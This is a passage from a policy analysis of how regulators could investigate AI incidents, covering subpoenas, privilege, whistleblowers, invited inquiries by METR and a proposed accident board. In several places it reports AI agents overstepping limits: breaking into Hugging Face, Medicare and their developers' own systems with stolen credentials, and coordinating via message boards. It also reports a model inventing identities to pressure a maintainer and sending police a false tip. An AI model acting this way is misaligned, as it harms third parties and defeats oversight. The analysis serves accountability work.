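Judges in these cases considered whether the company had good reason to expect litigation when it commissioned the report, and whether it would have produced much the same report anyway. They worked this out from contracts, budgets, distribution lists and testimony. The company must prove that the protection applies.

The exact standard varies by region. Federal courts in California, where OpenAI is based, can protect a document even if litigation was not the main reason for it. Federal courts in Pennsylvania require litigation to be the primary purpose, and those in Virginia require it to be the driving force. State courts have their own rules, so protection for the same report could differ from case to case.

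Putting lawyers in charge of an investigation already under way does little to make it privileged. Locke Lord (2017) summarises a case against the health insurer Premera, in which the security firm Mandiant was already at work when outside counsel took over supervision. The scope of the work stayed the same, and the court held that the change of supervision alone did not protect the later work. A developer whose engineers start an inquiry and then copy in the lawyers would be in a similar position.

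AI developers also have a strong business reason to learn why a model misbehaved, because they need to know before they train the next one. They would probably analyze the agents' reasoning or the training rewards even without a lawsuit, but they probably would not estimate what they might owe victims. A regulator should therefore expect a much weaker privilege claim over the technical analysis than over the liability estimate.

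OpenAI is not known to have publicly claimed privilege over CrowdStrike's work. If it did, its report would give a court mixed evidence. In one passage, OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as assisting counsel. In another, it says it engaged outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify changes to "technology, policies, and procedures". That second purpose resembles the one that hurt Clark Hill's privilege claim. OpenAI clearly had reason to expect litigation by July 20, but the outcome would also depend on the contract, any earlier work by CrowdStrike and who received its findings, none of which is public.

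Even if a court protected a forensic report, a regulator might get parts of it by showing need. The plaintiffs in the Experian case failed to show need because Mandiant had worked from copies of servers, and they could obtain the same copies and hire their own expert. The expense of doing so was not a sufficient reason. By the same logic, a regulator could not demand a developer's protected analysis of transcripts just to avoid spending what METR spent on computing. But OpenAI wiped some machines during its response. If nobody copied them first and an expert's notes are the only record of what they held, the regulator has no equivalent source. A similar argument would apply to any tests that experts ran on the internal research model before OpenAI restricted access to it.

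A regulator could ask the developer to share a privileged report voluntarily, but most US appeals courts do not let a company give such material to one agency and then claim privilege against everyone else. OpenAI would have to assume that Hugging Face's users could use a lawsuit to obtain anything it volunteered to the FTC. A regulator will usually have more success asking for a new factual account, signed by someone at the company, and the supporting records.

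### Scope and burden

A developer can also dispute a demand as too broad. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers refused to give the FTC reports showing whether they had obeyed an earlier order on their business practices. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, holding that an agency can investigate on mere suspicion, or to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand cannot be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Court added that a demand could be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the inquiry, that it exceeded the agency's power.

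Later courts have also considered burden, but a company usually has to show that complying would seriously disrupt its normal business. A large developer can rarely show this by pointing to cost alone. METR spent about $400,000 on computing to study roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, studying 30,000 would cost around $9 million, about what OpenAI was spending every 18 days on its own review of past runs.

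A developer can object to a demand for "all logs" as indefinite, because "logs" is vague, and as largely irrelevant, because most runs had nothing to do with the incident. These problems are more serious than the cost of complying. A judge would probably narrow the demand rather than reject it, but the argument could take months. A company that petitions the FTC to quash part of a demand does not have to comply with that part while the petition is pending.

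The regulator can avoid much of this by staging its request. It first asks for a list of runs, the results of agreed searches, and a random sample of the runs that don't match. It asks for more only if the sample gives it a reason to.

Suppose the list contains 20,000 runs and the searches match 1,200. The regulator reads 200 of the remaining 18,800 and finds that six are relevant. That is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the searches probably missed between 200 and 1,200 relevant runs. The regulator now has a concrete reason to demand a second search and can use the six transcripts to choose better search terms. The developer would have trouble calling this request a fishing expedition, because the evidence for it came from the developer's own records.

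### Demands that punish speech

A narrow and relevant demand can still be unlawful if the agency sent it to punish someone for protected speech. Media Matters, a non-profit that monitors the press and social media, had reported that advertisements on X appeared beside extremist posts. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the group's records as part of an inquiry into possible advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued, and in August a federal judge in Washington blocked the demand. She found that it was probably retaliation, relying partly on FTC officials' hostile public statements about the group and partly on how much the FTC had asked for. The FTC appealed. An appeals court had already upheld a similar order against the attorney general of Texas.

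AI companies and their executives often speak publicly about regulation, so a developer could also argue that a demand was retaliation for its speech. It would need evidence of that motive, and a serious intrusion into another company's systems gives a regulator an obvious lawful reason for the demand. METR, whose inquiry led to published criticism, might have a better claim if the FTC demanded its drafts and correspondence, but it would also need evidence of retaliation. A regulator can protect itself by recording why it wants each category of evidence before sending the demand, and by keeping its officials from publicly attacking the recipient.

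### Self-incrimination

The US Constitution gives people the right not to incriminate themselves, but the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that companies have no such right. OpenAI, for example, could not refuse to produce transcripts on the grounds that they might prove a crime. An employee who keeps company records must also produce them, even if they incriminate that employee. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that prosecutors could not tell a jury that it was the employee who produced them.

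An employee called to testify can refuse to answer a question if the answer could reasonably help to prosecute him or her. This is most likely to matter where someone may have destroyed records or lied to an official, since a careless decision to continue a test is not usually a crime. In a civil case, a judge or jury may hold a witness's silence against the witness, and sometimes against the employer. The government can compel testimony by granting immunity, which stops prosecutors from using that testimony against the witness. A regulator should consult the Justice Department first, because immunity for one engineer could ruin a later prosecution.

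EU law gives companies slightly more protection from questions but less for their lawyers' advice. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission can demand facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but cannot force a company to admit the infringement. The same limit would probably apply to requests under the AI Act. The Commission could require OpenAI to state when its staff first learned of the message board, but not to answer "Why did you fail to assess the risk that agents would escape?", because any direct answer would concede the failure.

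*Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) concerned two emails between a manager and a company's in-house lawyer, which officials had copied during a competition inspection. The Court of Justice held that EU privilege did not cover them, because an in-house lawyer is not independent of the employer. An earlier case limits the privilege to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. On a strict reading of these cases, the Commission could demand to see legal advice that OpenAI received from its own legal department, and even from its American law firm, when a US regulator could not. Both cases concerned competition law, so a developer would certainly contest their use under the AI Act.

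### Evidence abroad and in the cloud

A company has to produce the records it controls, wherever they are stored. A developer that rents cloud servers normally controls its own files on them, so it cannot withhold those files on the grounds that another company owns the servers or that the servers are in Ireland. If foreign law forbids the transfer, a US judge weighs that conflict but can still order production.

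The cloud provider may also hold useful records. OpenAI reports that on July 19 its agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which direct network traffic, in its public cloud environment. This may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. A cloud provider normally records such requests and the account that made them. A regulator could have OpenAI consent to the provider sending those records directly to the regulator.

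Foreign investigators can sometimes use American legal powers to get evidence. A federal statute lets a foreign tribunal, or anyone with an interest in its proceedings, ask a US court to order a person in the United States to provide documents or testimony. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the European Commission can count as a tribunal under this statute, although the Commission had opposed the request in that case. If a judge agreed, the Commission might use the statute to get the staff testimony and victims' records that it cannot demand under the AI Act. The FTC can also use its own powers to demand evidence for a foreign agency investigating similar consumer harm. Australia's consumer regulator could request such help, though a parliamentary committee probably could not.

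### Employees who come forward

Developers usually require staff to sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements do not excuse a witness from answering a lawful subpoena, and US courts generally will not enforce them to stop someone from reporting a crime. Federal law also protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who wants to help an investigation is much safer speaking to a regulator than to a journalist.

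California's SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Like the Act's reporting rules, the protection is limited by the definition of catastrophic risk, which an attack like the one on Hugging Face may not meet. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports to the government of any suspected legal violation.

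Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a private evaluator. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three employees over information shared with outside evaluators, which OpenAI says they mishandled. They would have had a stronger claim if they had taken the same information to the attorney general and reasonably believed that it showed a violation. European Union whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it might not protect an employee in San Francisco from dismissal.

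When the California Department of Justice announced its subpoena to OpenAI, it also asked anyone with information about such incidents to come forward. An informed employee can save investigators months by telling them which chat channel staff used to discuss the restart, which log the developer never searched, or who objected at the time. The regulator can then demand those records by name, which makes it much harder for the developer to sustain an objection to the demand's scope.

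Investigators should ask employees to describe records before accepting copies. An employee who downloads thousands of files may take privileged advice or users' conversations along with the evidence, and a judge might disqualify investigators who read that advice. If investigators do receive files, lawyers outside the investigation should remove anything privileged before the investigators open the files.

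## Who conducts the inquiry, and on whose terms

METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI on July 29, nine days after the company discovered that its agents had played a part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC sent its demands eleven weeks later. A developer that moves quickly can choose which outsiders see the evidence first and agree with them on terms that no judge or regulator has reviewed. An inquiry held with the developer's consent is called an invited investigation.

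### Five controls

An inquiry's independence depends on who sets its scope, selects the data, pays for it, approves the text and decides whether to publish. In August, METR and Redwood Research controlled some of these matters and OpenAI controlled others.

| Control | Who held it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mostly OpenAI | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates |
| Data | Mostly OpenAI | METR could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems |
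| Payment | METR | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Text | Shared | METR wrote it; OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public |
| Publication | Shared | METR could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI's redactions decided how much else appeared |

The seven questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. METR had published close equivalents of the first six before the agreement, and OpenAI requested the seventh. That question was reasonable because the benchmark contained impossible tasks, but it directed attention to the test's design. None of the seven covered decisions made by OpenAI's staff.

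OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13. OpenAI told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on June 26, but METR's terms did not let it check this. The inquiry's dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore could not investigate who at OpenAI knew what, and when, or whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. METR thinks the cyber filter OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it could not investigate that either.

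METR originally had two days on site. After it pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. METR also interviewed nine researchers in some depth. The extra visits mattered a great deal because the first set of transcripts was far from complete, but METR could not have required OpenAI to allow them.

METR looks most independent in its funding. It relies on donations and does not accept fees from developers, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it model access and tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR depends on developers mainly for access, which it cannot buy elsewhere.

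OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. Almost everything METR learned was non-public, so OpenAI could in principle have removed nearly all the findings. However, METR could always publish the broad terms of the inquiry and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR revised it for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. By contrast, the companies in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* approved which private evidence METR could disclose but, according to METR, "had no editorial control".

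OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's investigation. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. A regulator should not treat agreement between the two accounts as confirmation from two separate sources.

### The case for accepting an invitation

METR argues that developers should bring in independent researchers early, and calls its OpenAI inquiry "an excellent precedent". METR published its findings 28 days after it first arrived. OpenAI gave it unredacted transcripts, and busy researchers answered its questions at short notice. A regulator with a subpoena might have waited months for the same transcripts and received them from lawyers, with nobody available to explain them.

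METR also worries that if an invited investigator writes a harsh report, other developers may decide not to invite anyone after future incidents. METR discloses that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive claims. OpenAI therefore had some influence over the text even where it redacted nothing.

In his September letter, Senator Hawley requested the agreements with the investigators. Those agreements might show what OpenAI could have done if the two sides had failed to agree on a redaction, which is unclear from METR's summary. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, critics of the present arrangement argue more broadly that AI companies have too much control over how their incidents are investigated and reported, and a conflict of interest in using that control.

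Invited reviewers can still be critical. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic later gave METR access for two larger projects, so at least one developer did not punish a critical review. Anthropic might have reacted differently to a finding that exposed it to lawsuits.

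One of those projects, a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much redactions can remove. Anthropic gave METR internal data from mid-August to late October, and METR published its conclusions on November 5. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

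That warning makes METR's August statement about OpenAI more believable, because METR has shown that it will tell readers when important material is missing. Such statements are still limited, because readers of the Anthropic study learn that the missing findings mattered but cannot see them.

Even so, outsiders could not have done the study without an invitation. Forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi also quotes, observes that the acceleration is visible only if you count Anthropic's unreleased models.

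### METR's inquiry into Anthropic

METR is also investigating four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during cyber tests. The terms Anthropic announced in September are much better than those OpenAI gave.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days in three visits | Eight weeks, with extension by mutual agreement |
| Period | Dates that OpenAI set | Includes transcripts from outside the incidents' dates |
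| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Model access | None to the internal research model | Sampling access to the models |
| Redaction terms | Any non-public information | Not announced |
| Result | Published on August 26 | None public by late November |

Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reports that METR has sampling access, meaning it can give the models inputs and study their answers. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but an extension needs Anthropic's agreement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the November study of research speed is separate from this inquiry.

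Having to give an outsider a complete set of transcripts exposed an error in how Anthropic had chosen which ones to search. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR and before METR had read any, it discovered others with internet access that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

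Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, but it could still have missed some. If a search catches a fraction *r* of serious incidents, the chance that it finds all four known ones is *r*⁴, which is 5% when *r* is 0.47. Finding all four therefore rules out only a search that misses more than about half of serious incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. METR could test the search better by planting transcripts of invented incidents that Anthropic's staff had not seen.

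Anthropic changed its explanation as well. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that the models had been reckless. It had re-run the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

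To its credit, Anthropic published the correction itself, but a regulator that had closed its investigation in July would have recorded the wrong cause. The comparison also suggests that METR was at a disadvantage at OpenAI, where it could read the agents' reasoning but could not run the main model to test it.

### An accident board

The main alternative to invitation is a permanent public body like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other forms of transport. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the NTSB determines probable causes and issues safety recommendations. It does not fine anyone or decide who should pay damages.

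Three features make the NTSB model attractive for AI. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, so it does not need a company's permission to investigate. It can name an airline, an aircraft maker or a pilots' union as a "party" to an investigation. Parties supply engineers and test equipment and help collect facts, but they take no part in the board's analysis, and the NTSB does not let lawyers or insurers represent them. Finally, nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages, although the facts its investigators gather are generally available. People can therefore help the board find a cause with less fear that its conclusion will decide a lawsuit.

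Whether this would work for AI depends on several things that aviation investigators can take for granted.

Plane crashes get noticed, and the operator must notify the NTSB immediately. But when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, the government didn't know until the company told it 84 days later. An AI investigation board would have little to investigate unless developers were legally required to report incidents and monitoring was good enough to find them.

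Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders that keep a standard set of data. No US law requires AI developers to keep complete transcripts of agent runs, so a board could issue a valid subpoena and still receive a log with the important hours missing.

The party system also relies on rivalry. If an airline blames an engine, the engine maker's staff will look hard for a maintenance error, and each can correct the other in front of the board. This would work fairly well for the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal all had records or expertise and no reason to protect OpenAI. But when the July 19 agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI was the operator, the manufacturer and the victim, so the board would need its own experts to challenge the company's account. It could borrow them from universities or an AI institute, but a competitor's engineers should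 not see the model's training data.

Crash investigators can usually test a physical explanation, for example by examining a cracked part under a microscope and loading a similar one until it breaks. Explanations of a model's behaviour are less settled. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training and did not find one. An AI board should be free to publish competing explanations with the evidence for each, because it would be tempted to overstate what it knew if it had to name one probable cause.

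A major NTSB investigation commonly takes one to two years, and its findings are still useful because aircraft stay in service for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and may by then have trained the next one on the same faulty tasks. An AI board would therefore have to publish interim findings within weeks, as METR did, and correct them later.

The NTSB also relies on others to act on its recommendations. In aviation this is usually the Federal Aviation Administration, which can make them compulsory but does not always do so. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) objected that a House bill written after a deadly midair collision near Washington omitted many of its recommendations, including compulsory collision-warning equipment. No US regulator has general authority over the safety of AI development, so an AI board's recommendations would often go to the developer itself.

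Serious AI incidents appear to be frequent enough to keep a board busy, although a common objection is that they are too rare. In 2026, OpenAI alone reportedly admitted to more than 80, most of which would need only a short review. The NTSB handles a similar mix. Its budget papers report more than 1,000 domestic investigations, few of which become major inquiries.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

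The United States has already tried an accident board for computer security. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity called for review boards modelled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board the following year. The board had the same purpose as the NTSB but lacked its powers and staff. It could not issue subpoenas, and its members were officials and industry experts who kept their main jobs.

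Voluntary cooperation sometimes worked for the US Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 it published a severely critical report on Microsoft, whose errors had let hackers linked to China read US officials' email. Microsoft cooperated with the review, and as one of the government's largest suppliers it had strong reasons to. A company without such reasons could have declined. Board members from industry could also face a conflict of interest when reviewing a competitor. The board never produced the review of the SolarWinds hack that President Biden's executive order had made its first task, and instead examined a flaw in the widely used software Log4j.

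The board's weaknesses were well known. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed establishing the board in law and giving it a limited power to issue subpoenas. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee examined the board's record in a January 2024 hearing, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Congress did not pass the bill.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against telephone companies, and its work stopped. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators later asked DHS to restore the board.

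A board that exists only by executive order can be dissolved in a day, even in the middle of an inquiry. Establishing the board in law would help, but the 2023 draft would have kept it inside DHS, where the secretary would still have had considerable influence. Legal independence also has limits. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair before the vice chair's term ended. The NTSB continued its work, partly because its permanent investigators stay when a board member leaves.

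### Other candidates

Consumer regulators such as the FTC can demand records, but once they have proved a breach of consumer law, they can settle the case even if no one has found the cause of the incident. The FTC would therefore be a poor substitute for an investigator, though it would make a good enforcer alongside one.

An AI institute such as the UK's AISI has the technical skill to conduct the inquiry. In October, AISI and Anthropic published a joint review of an incident in one of AISI's own tests. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic re-ran the model from one point in the transcript, and it began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

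The incident happened in AISI's test environment, so AISI was investigating a failure that its own setup had contributed to. Any organisation that tests dangerous models can end up in this position. METR has searched its own evaluations for agents that hacked outsiders and found no evidence of any in its first scan. An institute should lend its experts to an inquiry into its own tests but should not run the inquiry.

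Political bodies may repeat what a developer tells them without checking it. Anthropic disclosed this autumn that Claude had sent police a false tip about a murder and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. The government's Super Intelligence Force responded that the company had told it the activity was over, according to *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report in The Insider that cites Bloomberg. The activity may well be over, but an investigator would have checked the transcripts before repeating the company's claim.

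Licensed auditors could examine developers regularly, so they would already know their systems when an incident occurred. If developers chose and paid their auditors, as companies do with financial auditors, strict firms could lose clients to lenient ones. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors and collecting their fees from the developers. An auditor that had approved the failed safeguards should never investigate the failure, because it would be judging its own work.

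Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for long periods. Anthropic has committed to hosting some, and McCandlish called METR's study of research speed a good illustration of why they are useful. Their great advantage in an incident is that they are already there. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI on July 5 could have seen the compromised package server before anyone rebuilt it and asked that day why the tests were about to resume.

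Embedded evaluators would also become witnesses. If an evaluator had seen the June 27 alert and agreed that the run could continue, investigators would have to question the evaluator along with OpenAI's staff. Evaluators may also grow sympathetic to a developer after years in its office, and a developer that grants access by contract can withdraw that access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with similar problems at US nuclear power plants by employing the resident inspectors itself and normally moving them after seven years. Embedded evaluators would be most useful for preserving evidence and alerting investigators, who should come from elsewhere.

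### Candour and punishment

Developers will report more incidents if reporting costs them less, but victims and the public have a fair claim to see negligence punished. A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose that a reported incident costs a developer *F* in penalties. If the developer hides it, there is a probability *p* that somebody finds out, and the developer then pays *F* plus an extra penalty *H* for concealment. On cost alone, it should report when

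*F* < *p*(*F* + *H*)

If the fine for an incident (*F*) is $10 million and the chance of detecting concealment (*p*) is 20%, the added penalty for concealment has to exceed $40 million to deter it. If the law halves *F* for developers that report promptly, that threshold falls to $15 million. If better monitoring raises *p* to 50%, it falls to $10 million, even with no discount for reporting. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, far below any of these figures.

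Some incidents, such as the Medicare breach, may be very unlikely to be discovered. OpenAI reported that one anyway, so developers consider more than penalties. A company preparing to sell shares or win government contracts has other reasons both to disclose an incident and to keep quiet about it.

Aviation offers a model for reducing penalties when people report problems. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could protect prompt reports of near misses and what staff tell safety investigators in interviews. It should not protect underlying records such as model transcripts and messages, or a developer could keep its worst evidence out of court by giving it to the safety board first. Anyone who destroyed records or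 lied to investigators should get no protection.

Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who followed the news could identify the developer from a report of 1,200 agents sharing a package server.

### Staff, computing and pay

METR's inquiry needed only three investigators, but it did not address most of the questions about OpenAI's conduct. A public investigator would need people who can read harness code, run models, analyse security logs and question witnesses. It would need them within days of an incident, so it could not hire them case by case.

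The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* shows that the vast majority of the agency's money goes on its workforce. The agency has roughly 400 staff and a budget of around $140 million a year. An AI board could be much smaller but would spend a larger share on computing. Forty people at an average cost of $300,000 would come to $12 million a year. Six major inquiries a year, each with $1.5 million of computing, would add $9 million. Secure rooms, legal work and smaller cases would add another $9 million, bringing the total to $30 million a year, about what OpenAI was spending every two months to review its agents' past runs. These figures are rough, and one large re-run with hundreds of interacting agents could exceed the whole computing budget.

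Offering competitive salaries would be harder than funding the board as a whole. Most US federal employees earn less than about $200,000, and an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that, much of it in shares. Congress already lets federal banking and securities regulators pay above the normal scale and could let the board do the same. Some experts will accept less for interesting work, as METR and AISI have found, but the board would still lose people to the companies it investigates.

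Staff who come from a developer may own shares in it, and those who hope to work for one may hesitate to embarrass it. The board should make investigators sell any shares in developers and keep them off cases about a recent employer. A one- or two-year ban on joining a company they have investigated would also be sensible. Stricter rules would leave the board with very few people who understand the systems.

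### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress put forward several relevant proposals in 2026. None appears to have become law by late November.

| Proposal | What it would create | Role after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Draft from Senator Mark Warner, July | An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board | Concerned with testing models before public release |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Incident reports and review by independent verification organisations | Receives reports and checks developers |
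| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, September | A five-member board that does not regulate | Investigates, with subpoenas and public reports |
| ROOT CAUSE Act, November | A National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Reviews incidents; no enforcement power and no findings of liability |

The draft published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) would have helped little in July, because OpenAI did not intend to release its internal research model. The FRONTIER Act would give officials more information but rely on private verifiers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act was waiting for a committee hearing in September. According to one sponsor's office, the wider package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. If Congress did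 that without creating an investigator, the states could lose duties they have only just imposed.

Senator Edward Markey's September bill comes closest to the NTSB model. It would create a board whose members are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them. The anonymity problem applies to that system, and because reporting would be voluntary, it would not have forced OpenAI to report the message board in May.

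Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. Having sponsors from both parties gives it a better chance of passing than a bill from one party. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes rules on conflicts of interest and access to information, and a majority vote to open each investigation, but doesn't mention subpoena power. CISA is part of DHS, which dismissed the last review board. If the new board also relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, it would have both of that board's main weaknesses.

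Markey's board would cover federal civilian systems and other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. The Medicare portal belonged to a foreign government, and few people would call Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, critical infrastructure. Unless the final text covers any AI system that enters someone else's computers without permission, the board's lawyers could spend the first weeks after an attack like July's arguing about whether it may investigate.
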